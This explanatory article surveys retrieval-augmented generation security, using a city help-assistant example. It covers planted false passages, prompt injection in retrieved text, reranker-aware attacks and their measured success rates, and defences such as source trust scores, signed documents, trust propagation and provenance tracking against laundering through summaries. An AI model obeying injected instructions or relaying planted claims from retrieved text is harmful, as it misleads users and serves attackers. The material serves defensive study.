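# Reranking retrieved text by relevance, safety and source trust

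## How retrieval ranks chunks, and why text written to match the query wins

Trust-aware reranking is a method for choosing which passages a language model reads before it answers a question. It refines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a query using passages fetched from a document collection. Facebook's AI research group introduced RAG in 2020, according to Mu, Hu and colleagues' review, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). RAG gives a model facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data, and it is now used in customer-support assistants, company search tools and the written answers of some web search engines.

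A RAG system usually picks the passages closest in meaning to the query. This works well as long as everyone who contributes to the collection is honest, but a dishonest contributor can get a passage in front of the model just by writing it to closely match the question. Trust-aware reranking therefore orders the candidates by relevance to the query and also by the safety of the text and trust in its source.

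### One query through the pipeline

Suppose a city runs a help assistant that searches its web pages, staff manuals and a few local forums. A resident asks, "When does the Mill Road recycling centre close on Saturdays?"

Before the question arrives, the operator has cut every document into chunks, the passages that the system stores, retrieves and ranks as units. Mu and colleagues warn that a model loses the central point of a large chunk, while a small one can split a thought. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tried sizes from 128 to 512 characters, roughly one to five sentences, in their preprint *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.

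When the resident's question comes in, the system embeds it too and compares its vector with those of the chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the query's vector, c is the chunk's vector, q · c is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the query is (3, 4) and a chunk about opening hours is (4, 3). Their product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A chunk about bus fares at (5, 0) gets 15/25 = 0.60. The retriever keeps the highest-scoring chunks as the candidate pool. Some systems use the product without dividing by the lengths, and some use a keyword score such as BM25, which is higher for chunks that share words with the query, especially rare ones.

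A reranker then reorders the candidate pool, and the top few chunks go into the model's prompt as its context. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of ten chunks and a context of five.

Systems rank chunks in two stages because reranking every chunk would take too much computation. The retriever embeds query and chunk separately, so the operator can compute the vectors of a million chunks in advance, and a new question requires only one embedding and a fast search. But each chunk's single vector has to serve every question anyone might ask. A cross-encoder, the common kind of reranker, reads the query and one chunk as a single text and returns one relevance score for the pair. It can detect that a chunk mentions Mill Road but gives only the weekday hours. The system can't compute this score until the question arrives and has to run the cross-encoder on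 every candidate for each new question, so builders apply it only to the pool of chunks the retriever returns. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a preprint on planted text, reports an added delay of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Some builders use a general language model as the reranker. In the listwise version, the builder puts the whole pool into a prompt and the model returns a ranking. Yin and colleagues measured the effect on honest product searches using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most credit for relevant items near the top. Reranking raised nDCG over the first five results from 0.61 to 0.68 after keyword retrieval and from 0.68 to 0.72 after embedding retrieval. Builders therefore have a good reason, unrelated to security, to install a reranker.

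### What the relevance score measures

The retriever and the reranker differ in how finely they compare, but both score a chunk using only the query and the chunk's text. The score doesn't depend on who published the text, why it was written, or whether it is true. If the city's own page and a stranger's post contain the same sentence about Mill Road, they get the same relevance score. Changing "four o'clock" to "noon" in that sentence should hardly move its score, because it still answers the question just as directly.

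Ranking takes two inputs, the chunk and the query. Whoever writes a chunk fully controls the first and can often guess the second, since people ask predictable questions. This remains true with a cross-encoder, which measures topical match more closely. Nie and colleagues describe the passages it scores highly as locally coherent and containing an answer, and a false answer in clear prose fits that description.

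*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that, after simple edits, embedding models and rerankers often ranked passages with foreign content above the relevant ones. Language models judging relevance often gave such passages perfect scores, and toxic content generally did not make the attack less successful. Scores can also be wrong without an attacker. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) shows that embedding retrievers favour short texts, matches near the beginning and literal overlap with the query, so much that a text with these features can outrank the passage containing the factual evidence.

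### False claims and injected instructions

A planted chunk is one that an attacker has put into the collection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) list ways to do this, such as editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or a website that the operator's crawler will collect, and using insider access to a company's private documents. A comment on a community page can be enough. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

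An attacker's planted text can work in two ways. Suppose a waste-removal firm wants the city's assistant to send it customers. It might plant a false claim that Mill Road has closed for good and that residents now book the firm's van, which works if the model uses the claim as evidence. Or it might plant a prompt injection, which is text in retrieved material that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. The injection would make the assistant recommend the firm whatever the resident asked.

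A detector can look for injected instructions because they address the model, which few honest documents do. Zou and colleagues point to earlier work in which detectors caught injections at a very high rate with few false alarms. The false passage about the closure of Mill Road has no such mark. It reads like a council notice, and a reader with only the text could not tell that it is false. To catch it, a system needs information about where the text came from, or other chunks that contradict it.

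In practice, a builder should expect some planted text to be part claim and part instruction. Several of the attacks in *Can It Reach the Generator?* are called prompt injection but are written as a persuasive review or a chain of reasons, without the usual markers of an injected command.

### Relevance, safety and source trust

Trust-aware reranking gives each chunk three scores. The relevance score, r, measures how well the chunk matches the query, using embedding similarity or a trained ranking model. The safety score, s, estimates from the text itself how likely the chunk is to be free of instructions aimed at the model and of harmful or manipulated content. The source trust score, t, estimates how much the source can be relied on, based on where the chunk came from. These scores are easy to confuse, and t is especially easy to misread as the probability that a chunk is true. Three honestly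 written chunks from the city's collection show how the scores differ.

Suppose someone posts on a forum that nobody at the city has heard of, "They changed the hours in March, Mill Road shuts at four on Saturdays now." The post is correct. It answers the question, so r is high, and the text contains nothing unsafe, so s is high. But t is low, because the account and the site are both unknown. A system that gives t a lot of weight will lose this chunk and the right answer it contains.

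The city's page still lists six o'clock because no one has updated it since February. It scores high on relevance (r), safety (s) and source trust (t), even though the time is wrong. No weighting of r, s and t will demote it, because none of them measures whether the information is current.

The third chunk comes from the city's security manual, which quotes a typical injection so that staff can recognise one. If an employee asks how to spot a manipulated document, r is high, and t is high too because the source is the city's own security office. Yet s is low, because the text contains an instruction aimed at a language model, and a detector that reads only the text will flag it. The low score is partly an error, since the author meant no harm and the employee needs the page. But the hazard is real, because a model can obey a quoted instruction as readily as a planted one.

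### What PoisonedRAG established

A relevance score alone does little to stop an attacker who has written several chunks for one question. The standard demonstration is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues posted in early 2024 and presented at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference, in August 2025. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public question sets, picked a wrong answer for each question, and planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The retriever fetched the five most similar texts and passed them to the model without reranking. In the harder setting, the attacker could not see the retriever, the rest of the collection or the answering model.

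With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack success rate (the share of attacked queries on which the system gives the attacker's answer) was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly.

Another figure from the preprint by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) helps explain these rates. On Natural Questions, the planted texts filled 96% of the five places in the context, so the model read almost nothing except the attacker's text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise reports that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The attack's success therefore depends as much on crowding out correct texts as on how persuasive the planted texts are.

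A planted chunk has to be retrieved and then mislead the model, and Zou and colleagues ran comparisons that separate these two steps. On Natural Questions, strings of near-random characters fitted to the retriever took 99% of the retrieved places but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. Plain false passages, with nothing added to help them rank, took 48% of the places and succeeded on 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA they took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A false statement about a topic is still text about that topic, and researchers have since measured higher similarity scores for plain false statements. Prompt injections succeeded on 62% of the questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 71% from MS-MARCO, so false claims were usually more dangerous than prompt injections on these collections.

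PoisonedRAG is now dated, because its models are from 2023 and its default pipeline has no second ranking step. It is still a fair account of what happens when a system selects text for the context by similarity alone, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a system with a reranker.

### Seven attacks through a full pipeline

*Can It Reach the Generator?*, a May 2026 preprint, covers three families of attacks from product search, where a seller wants an assistant to recommend their products. IOA adds a fixed text that overrides the model's task. CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a second language model to write the planted text and revise it based on the target's output. RAF, SRP and STS are gradient-based attacks, in which a program with full access to the target model's internals searches for a string of tokens that raises the product's rank.

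Yin and colleagues ran all seven on Amazon product listings, with 200 queries for each of two retrievers, one using keywords and one using embeddings. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reranked the listings and wrote the answers. They counted an attack as successful if the altered product was one of the three recommendations in the answer.

In their first experiment, they kept the pool of ten fixed, with the altered listing in last place, and varied only the steps that followed. Adding an ordinary relevance reranker raised the attacks' success rate by 16.5 percentage points on average. IOA and the three attacks with model-written text rose from tenth place to between third and fourth, and their success rate increased by 25.5 points. The gradient-based attacks reached only seventh or eighth place and gained 4.5 points.

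Cutting the reranked list to five before it reached the answering model reduced the attackers' gain by 4.6 points on average, but the effect varied by attack. IOA lost only half a point because the reranker had nearly always put it in the top five. TAP lost 17 points and ended lower than it had been without a reranker, because many of its listings had risen only to between sixth and tenth place. On a fixed pool, attackers still did about 12 points better with the reranker and the cut than with no reranker.

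Some of that promotion follows from the design. A listing that starts last can only stay there or rise when the list is reordered, and an untouched listing in that position would often rise too. The position itself also helped. When Yin and colleagues moved the same altered product from sixth to tenth place in the reranker's input, IOA's chance of a top-three rank rose by about 35 points, while the answering model, given the list directly, was less likely to recommend the product from the later place. The planted text therefore doesn't account for all of the 16.5 points. The gap between the families is harder to attribute to position, because they all started from the same place.

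The second experiment also included the retrieval step. Yin and colleagues chose listings that the clean system had ranked tenth after reranking, put each altered listing back into the collection, indexed it again and ran the whole pipeline. Only the top five listings went to the answering model, so none of these could have reached it without the attack. The table gives the mean over the two retrievers, rounded to whole percentages.

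| Attack | Entered the pool of ten | Entered the context of five | Appeared in the answer | Appeared in the answer with a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| CORE-review | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| TAP | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| IOA | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| RAF, SRP and STS (mean) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

IOA was strong once its listings reached the reranker, but the retriever dropped two in five of them because the fixed text IOA adds is unrelated to the shopper's query and weakens the listing's match with it. CORE-reason did slightly better in the full pipeline than with a fixed pool, because its text stays so close to the query that the retriever promoted it. An attacker's text therefore gets through every stage by matching the query.

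Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the threat. Their results support this for listings that started in tenth place, but much less for those that started in sixth, just outside the context. For the sixth-place listings, success averaged about 33% across the seven attacks and both retrievers, both with a fixed pool and in the full pipeline, and CORE-reason reached 75.5% with embedding retrieval. A more realistic pipeline therefore does little to keep out a chunk that is already nearly relevant enough.

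The study has not been peer reviewed, and its scope is narrow. It tested product recommendations rather than factual answers, the listings had no ratings or sales history, and the authors chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable. A stronger model might well resist more, but measuring how much would require repeating the study with other models and other kinds of collection.

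### Where reranking does weaken an attack

By contrast, *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that reranking makes earlier attacks much less successful, but that an attack designed with the reranker in mind stays effective, in some cases with a single planted document.

Nie and colleagues measured both halves of that finding. Across three question sets and six answering models, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84 to 93% of queries when the pipeline was only a retriever and a model. Once they added chunking and a reranker, its success rate fell to between 12 and 17%. Joint-GCG, which attacks the retriever and the answering model together, fell from about 90% to between 27 and 37%. Their own attack, designed for the full pipeline, stayed between 89 and 96%, and they assume the attacker has no access to the victim's models. When they fitted the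 same attack to the retriever alone, it succeeded on about 14% of queries.

The reranker can't be credited with all of that fall, because chunking was introduced in the same step. With chunks of 128 characters, the best surviving piece of a PoisonedRAG document kept a median of 32% of the whole document's similarity to the query, so chunking alone accounted for much of the fall before any reranker ran. The preprint's figures also need some care, because in one place its text reports that success stays at 91.5% or more across a range of settings where its table shows 71.6%.

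*SilentRetrieval* better isolates the reranker's effect, which is modest. Adding a small cross-encoder lowered the rate at which planted text reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and the attack success rate by 10.7 points. Larger rerankers lowered the top-ten rate to about 68% but were slower. Combining a small cross-encoder with hybrid retrieval, which uses both embedding and keyword search, lowered the top-ten rate to 67.3% and left an attack success rate of 41.5%.

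Two differences in set-up explain much of why a reranker promotes attacks in one study and suppresses them in the others. The first is where the attacks start. PoisonedRAG's texts start at the top of the pool, so reranking can only lower them, while Yin and colleagues' listings start at the bottom and can only rise. The second is the kind of reranker. *SilentRetrieval* and Nie and colleagues use cross-encoders, which return a relevance score and don't follow instructions. Yin and colleagues use a language model working from a prompt, so planted text can influence its ranking in the same way as it influences the answer. No one has yet tested both kinds of reranker on the same attacks from the same starting positions, so how much each difference contributes is a guess.

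### What an ordinary reranker protects against

This evidence suggests that an ordinary reranker is fairly good at filtering out text whose vector scores well in retrieval but which answers the query badly, such as near-random strings, passages that lose their sense when the system cuts them into chunks, and tokens tuned to another model. A reranker also improves honest results, so an operator gives up almost nothing to get this protection.

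A relevance reranker does little against a fluent passage that answers the question falsely, because it gives high scores to passages that answer the question. It also does little against an attacker who has planned for it. A cross-encoder that scores each chunk on its own will give five near-copies of one false passage five high scores, so together they can fill the context. If the reranker is a language model, the operator must defend it against injection too, and it processes the planted text before the answering model does.

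A better relevance model would not close these gaps, because its inputs would still be the query and the chunk's text, and the attacker writes the text. The useful extra information is the chunk's provenance, which records who published and wrote it, how it arrived and how it has changed since. An attacker cannot improve that record by rewording the chunk.

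## Scoring how far a source can be trusted

A source trust score, t, depends on records that a system must make when a document arrives. If the city's help assistant stores only text and vectors, nobody can tell later which chunks came from the council's own pages and which came from a forum. Much of the work of scoring trust is therefore careful labelling, and many failures begin with a wrong or missing label.

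### From arrival to score

The ingestion program should assign each incoming document a source identity based on the channel that delivered it, such as a staff login or a web address that the crawler has verified. It should never take the identity from the document's own text, because anyone can type "Official notice from the City Council" at the top of a page. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a related rule in Aegis, an open-source memory store for AI agents. Whoever writes to the store may declare a trust level no higher than their own.

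The program then copies the identity and the rest of the provenance onto every chunk it cuts from the document. These labels have to stay attached when the operator re-cuts the collection or moves it to a new database, because without them the origin of every chunk is unknown.

The builder also has to choose whether to score channels, authors or documents. A score for a whole channel is easy to assign and rests on plenty of evidence, but it gives a retired site manager who posts the correct hours the same trust as the waste firm's fake account. Scoring each author separates the two, but most authors have posted too little to judge, and a dishonest one can open a new account. Scoring each document is the most precise option but needs the most evidence. A sensible compromise is to use the author's score when there are enough reports on that author, and otherwise the publisher's or channel's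 score.

New and unidentified sources need a default score, which the three fixed scales described below set at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.1. A low default hurts honest newcomers, such as the forum user who was right about Mill Road closing at four, but a high one helps attackers, because anyone whose score has fallen below it can start again under a new name. The default should also be no higher than the score of a source identified as untrusted. Aegis gives untrusted web content 0 and unknown content 0.5, so an untrusted web page scores higher if its label is lost before scoring.

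After that, the operator revises the scores as evidence comes in. The methods below differ mainly in how much evidence they need and who supplies it.

### Fixed values

The method that takes the least work is to give each channel a fixed trust value. Aegis uses 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1.0 for system content. A user's messages count as internal or privileged, while tool output, retrieved web pages and text written by other agents count as untrusted. The operator can assign these values as soon as a document arrives, without judging whether it is true.

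Channel values suit a system that mainly needs to separate its own records from everything else. They are too coarse for a collection made mostly of web pages, where a national health service and a spam blog would both score 0. Giving each type of source a fixed value separates the two. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) sets the following values for health information and tests them on a small constructed collection.

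| Source type | Trust value |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

A reviewer can read this table in a minute and dispute any line of it, which is an advantage over a learned score. But the numbers are Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's judgements, neither learned from data nor checked against an independent measure of credibility. A table made for medicine also won't fit every subject, since a peer-reviewed journal, for example, is not an authority on a recycling centre's opening hours.

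The table also works only if the documents are sorted by type correctly. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker who gets a misleading text labelled as peer-reviewed avoids the penalty entirely. The operator should therefore assign types from its own list of known publishers rather than from a document's metadata, which the attacker may have supplied.

### Counting good and bad reports

Fixed values ignore how a source has behaved. If people check some of a source's claims and record each as good or bad, the operator can score it by counting:

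t = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A source's score is its number of good reports plus 1, divided by its total number of reports plus 2. A new source scores 1/2 = 0.5, and a source with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 19/22 = 0.86. The added 1 and 2 limit the effect of a single report. One good report raises a new source's score to 0.67, while the plain proportion of good reports would be 1.0.

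The formula is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion, assuming every proportion was equally likely at the start. In the preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) keep a Beta-based score for each source, tie it to an authenticated identity, and update it only with reports that someone has checked.

Counting also combines well with a fixed table. The operator can treat the table's value, t₀, as if it were worth m earlier reports:

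t = (good + m × t₀) / (good + bad + m)

Setting t₀ = 0.5 and m = 2 gives the first formula. If a forum user starts at t₀ = 0.40 and the operator gives that starting score the weight of ten reports (m = 10), 18 good reports and 2 bad ones bring the score to (4 + 18)/(10 + 20) = 0.73. A larger m makes the score change more slowly, which protects against a few false reports but delays the recognition of a good newcomer.

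A trust score based on counts of good and bad reports is slow to drop when a source with a long record becomes unreliable. A source with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones needs 17 more bad reports in a row before its score falls below 0.5, and one with 180 good and 20 bad needs 161. An attacker can also earn trust by posting correct answers for months before planting a false one.

### Agreement between sources

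Checking claims by hand is slow. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024; peer-reviewed, EMNLP 2025) presents RA-RAG, a system that instead cross-checks sources and estimates each one's reliability from how often it agrees with the others.

The operator first groups the collection by source and generates checking questions from the documents. A page blaming COVID-19 on 5G networks, for instance, yields the question "What causes COVID-19?" A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. If the documents don't support an answer, a checking model replaces it with "I don't know". Another model groups answers that mean the same thing.

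The sources then vote on each question. Every source starts with a weight of 1, so the first round is a plain majority vote, and the winning answer becomes the provisional truth. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out the questions where it had no answer. The system turns reliability into a new voting weight,

v = N × w − 1

where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. N stands for the largest possible number of different answers. A source that agreed only as often as a random pick among N answers would have w = 1/N and a weight of zero, and one that did worse would have a negative weight.

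In one of their examples, six sources were asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three had no answer. A majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the correct one. These give weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so 2017 wins the weighted vote by 4.34 to 1.48.

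To answer a real question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have supplied an answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. RA-RAG's final vote is over answers, but a reranker can use w directly as t.

Another simulation used nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. Plain voting got much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG remained robust with up to seven.

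They also tested the method on three real sources, using Google News as the evidence for cross-checking. For two politicians, it estimated reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.54, against 0.17 and 0.61 from the verdicts of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account on X that posts breaking news, it estimated 0.66, against 0.74 from manual checks. Those are good estimates for a method that needs no human verdicts, but their accuracy depends on how much has been published about a source's claims. The method judged 95% and 93% of the politicians' claims correctly, because there was plenty of public information about them. For the X account the figure was only about 80%, because its news was too recent to have much other coverage. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against, and the same problem would arise with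 the opening hours of a single recycling centre.

### Spreading a little feedback across many documents

Agreement can show which documents belong together, but not which group is right. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a small amount of human feedback to decide which group to trust. An earlier version of this idea is TrustRank, a 2004 web search method that started with a few sites people had checked and passed trust along their links.

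Li and Chen's system, TrustPropRAG, builds a graph in which each document is a node. It links two documents as supporting each other if they share a source or if a language-inference model judges that they agree, and as contradicting each other if the model judges that they conflict. Each link has a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The system then looks for the trust scores that make this total as small as possible:

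sum over supporting pairs of c × (tᵢ − tⱼ)²
+ sum over contradicting pairs of c × (tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)²
+ λ × sum over documents with feedback of (tᵢ − yᵢ)²

The supporting term pulls two documents' scores together. The contradicting term pushes their scores to add up to 1, so the two documents can't both be highly trusted. In the feedback term, y is close to 1 for a document that users marked reliable and close to 0 for one they marked unreliable, and λ sets how heavily the feedback counts.

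Suppose the city's web page and its staff manual both say that Mill Road is open on Saturdays, and a planted page says that it has closed for good. The web page supports the manual, and the manual contradicts the planted page. Without feedback, scores of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the web page, manual and planted page fit equally well, and so does 0.5 for all three. If a user marks the web page as reliable, and we take y as exactly 1, the best fit is (1, 1, 0), so one report determines all three scores. If a user wrongly marks it as unreliable, the best fit is (0, 0, 1), which gives the planted page full trust.

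In a larger graph, other reports can outweigh a wrong one, and a report's influence shrinks with distance. Li and Chen tested this on three public question sets, each with 300 questions and roughly 800 to 1,000 documents. Half the questions came with false documents generated with the PoisonedRAG method. The feedback was simulated and covered 30% of the documents. TrustPropRAG ranked documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity to the query. In one test, accuracy changed little for trust weights between 0.5 and 0.8.

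The share of factual documents in a five-document context rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. The share of correct answers rose less, by 3 to 11 percentage points over the best competing method. Feedback on 10% of documents was enough to produce most of the benefit. Even with 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy was higher than with no feedback.

Part of this gain comes from the set-up. Two of the question sets have no source information, so Li and Chen put factual documents into one set of simulated sources and false documents into another, a cleaner split than exists among real publishers. When they removed the source links and relied on the language-inference model, the share of factual documents fell from 92% to 79%, compared with 51% for ordinary retrieval and 62% for feedback applied only to the documents that received it. The 79% is a better estimate of what spreading feedback achieves on its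 own.

TrustPropRAG is also hard to scale because it compares every pair of documents. Building the graph for 1,037 documents took about 18 minutes. At the same rate, a million documents would take over 30 years, so a larger system would have to compare only documents already retrieved as similar.

### Signed documents

Some organisations control most of what goes into their collections and can demand proof of origin. Patil (2026), in the preprint *RAGShield*, applies a practice from software supply chains to government collections. (A separate system of the same name deals with numerical claims.)

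Each document arrives with an attestation, a signed record of its origin. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and signs it together with the source's name and the time. Only the holder of the publisher's private key can make that signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The ingestion program removes hidden characters, recomputes the hash and rejects documents whose signature is missing or forged.

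A valid signature shows who signed the text and that it hasn't changed since, but the trust score comes from a separate scale. Patil gives 1.0 to authoritative texts such as the US Code, 0.8 to agency publications, 0.6 to institutional reports, 0.3 to public comments and 0.1 to unsigned or older content of unknown origin. Where full signing isn't available, the weaker evidence limits the score. A source verified only by its secure web address can score at most 0.5. Recording the document's hash at ingestion raises the limit to 0.6, and cross-checking against several official sources raises it to 0.8.

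Patil tested the design on 500 passages with 63 attack documents. Signature checks alone stopped every outside attack, including those with forged signatures, but did not stop insiders with valid keys. Insider attacks succeeded on 8% of queries, or 11% when the insiders adapted to the defence, the same rates as with no defence. Adding checks that compare new documents with trusted ones brought both rates to zero, provided the existing collection was clean. When 5% of the collection was already poisoned, attacks succeeded on 5.7% of queries.

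The experiment was small, used simulated signatures, and had little room to show improvement, since attacks on the undefended system succeeded only 8 to 13% of the time. The cryptography, which is well understood, is a stronger reason to use signatures than these results. The city could sign its own pages and manuals, but it can't make forum users sign their posts, and a valid signature on its page about Mill Road wouldn't show that the page is outdated.

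### Risk that depends on the question

The methods described so far give each source a single score, whatever the question. But the waste firm's website is a good source for the firm's phone number and a poor one for advice on whether residents should hire a van. In *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026) therefore score each page separately for each question.

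A reviewer rates the pair from 0 to 1 on four points: the source's stake in the question (I), how strongly it argues for one side (A), how poorly it discloses its interest (O) and how independent it appears (P). The risk is the geometric mean:

risk = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

Suppose the firm runs a page comparing disposal options that looks like neutral advice, and a reviewer rates it 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. Its risk is 0.87. If any of the four ratings is 0, the risk is 0. This happens when the question is about the firm's phone number, because the firm has no relevant stake in the answer and I is 0. It also happens with full disclosure.

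Zhou and colleagues use the resulting score to set a page's priority for review, not as the probability that the page is false. They propose four actions: pass the page on, pass it on with a note about the source's stake in the subject, exclude it, or send it to a person. Pages with missing information go to a person. The note is the most useful option for honest sources that have a stake in the subject, because excluding a manufacturer's page, for example, can remove the only accurate specifications.

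The evidence so far comes from a pilot in which two reviewers divided 200 web pages between them, so no page was rated twice. Of the 186 pages they could score, 39% reached the threshold of 0.5. The share was 55% for product and software questions, 24% for politics, and 20% for health, finance and local services. Nobody has yet measured whether the triage improves answers. Patil handles sensitive questions more simply, by raising the minimum trust a source needs to 0.8 for legal and medical queries and 0.6 for financial ones.

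### Borrowed, stolen and copied trust

Suppose the city's page about Mill Road has a comment box, and someone writes, "This site has closed, book a van instead." If the crawler stores the whole page as one document, the comment can end up in its own chunk with the city's name and trust score. Patil's rule that every chunk takes its parent document's label would cause this error, and signing the whole page would make the comment look more official. The crawler should separate the page by author before splitting it into chunks, and give each comment its writer's score. A reviewer can find such errors by sampling high-trust chunks and checking who wrote each one. Usernames and reply markers are obvious signs of a comment.

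A trusted source can also be taken over. Hwang and colleagues name hacked accounts as a limitation of RA-RAG, because its scores stay the same until the next scheduled update. Insiders are a greater threat, since they can change a document that the system has already accepted. In Patil's test, replacing documents this way succeeded on 17.5% of queries against the full defence. Patil proposes keeping the original hash so that any change is visible. The system can then treat an edited document as new and give it little trust until someone reviews it. Other signs of a takeover are a burst of new pages, a sudden change of subject, and statements that contradict the source's earlier pages. The count-based score falls too slowly to help, so an operator needs a way to suspend a source by hand.

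Copying makes one source look like several. Suppose three of five sources repeat the waste firm's text and the other two are honest. If the two groups disagree on every checking question, the false answer wins RA-RAG's first vote by three to two. The copies then have a reliability of 1 and a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4 each, while the honest sources have a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1 each. The false answer wins the next vote by 12 to −2 and keeps winning after that. Unreliable sources that make separate mistakes are easier to handle, because their wrong answers rarely match.

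An operator can reduce the damage by grouping sources with the same owner or nearly identical text and giving each group one vote. Shared wording, shared unusual errors and publication within a few hours of each other suggest copying. Much copying is innocent, as when newspapers reprint an agency story, but it adds no independent evidence.

### Feedback that punishes honest sources

An attacker can also target trust scores that are updated from experience. Kumar and Sahaym note that an attacker may aim to reduce trust in honest sources, as well as to get false text accepted. The waste firm, for example, could repeatedly complain about correct answers from the city's page. Li and Chen's result with 40% wrong labels is only partly reassuring, because an attacker would concentrate false reports on the few documents that matter.

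A system can do the same harm without an attacker if it treats its own decisions as evidence. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks some chunks from an honest source and the operator counts each block as a bad report. The source's trust score falls even though no one has found an error in its text. Its next chunks are then easier to block, and each new block lowers the score again. Kumar and Sahaym made this mistake in an earlier version of their work, which used the filter's own decisions to measure a source's reliability. They withdrew that version's results and now require checked reports from a process independent of the filter.

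Independent reports can still be one-sided, because a source that never reaches the context gets no reports and so can't recover. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon updated their source-type values over ten queries, using ground-truth labels in place of user feedback. Government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995 and peer-reviewed ones from 0.95 to 1.0. Blogs, user posts, AI-generated text and unknown sources kept their starting values because none had appeared in the top five, so the gap between the two groups widened even with ideal feedback.

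Warning signs include scores that drift towards 0 or 1, and honest sources that lose trust without any confirmed error. An operator can guard against both by regularly checking a random sample of low-trust and blocked chunks, limiting how far a score can move in a day, and recording which report caused each change.

Experiments have not yet shown how much updated trust scores help against real attacks. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, source identity alone perfectly separated planted documents from honest ones, so they claim no result on how well trust scores detect planted documents. Their tests of the full pipeline also assume that nobody has corrupted the checked reports.

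### How text loses its origin

Even a correct label can disappear when a system rewrites text. Suppose the city's assistant summarises popular forum threads every night and saves the summaries in its own collection. The waste firm's post about Mill Road becomes a sentence in a document written by the city's assistant. Louck (2026), in the preprint *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering. Besides summaries, he describes trusted tools that return text an attacker supplied, and planted items that appear to confirm one another.

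He argues that a defence can't be sound under laundering if it bases trust on the text or on a record of how one text led to another, because the attacker can influence both. Karunanidhi accepts that this objection applies to his own trust values, which are reliable only if attackers cannot raise the trust level of what they write.

Louck's remedy is to record an item's origin when the system first writes it and keep that record through every later step. A summary is then trusted only as much as its least trusted input, and so is the output of a tool that received untrusted text. Trust can rise only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the information, or if the user approves the specific action it would lead to, so ten copies of a forum post are trusted no more than one. The rule for summaries is strict, because one forum post among nine council documents lowers the whole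 summary to the forum's level. An operator can avoid most of that loss by summarising high-trust and low-trust material separately.

Louck tested the design with eight language models acting as agents that could make payments, change settings or send data. Laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time both with no defence and against a defence that scored the trustworthiness of the text, and 47% of the time against one that tracked how items derived from each other. Louck's design stopped all of them and still allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed. A stricter tracking defence, which refused anything with an unclear history, stopped laundering through summaries, but trusted tools still let 74% of attacks through.

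The perfect score is less surprising given that the benchmark is Louck's own and his rule forbids exactly the actions the benchmark counts as attacks. The computer-checked proof covers a small model with three memory items and two sessions, and extending it to larger systems relies partly on a hand-written argument. The guarantee also assumes that the system identifies each incoming channel correctly.

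The larger limit for a question-answering system is that the design protects actions but not answers. Louck reports that planted text continued to bias answers under every defence he tested, including his own. Origin binding can give a reranker the right value of t for a laundered chunk, but the reranker still has to use that value to keep the chunk out of the context.

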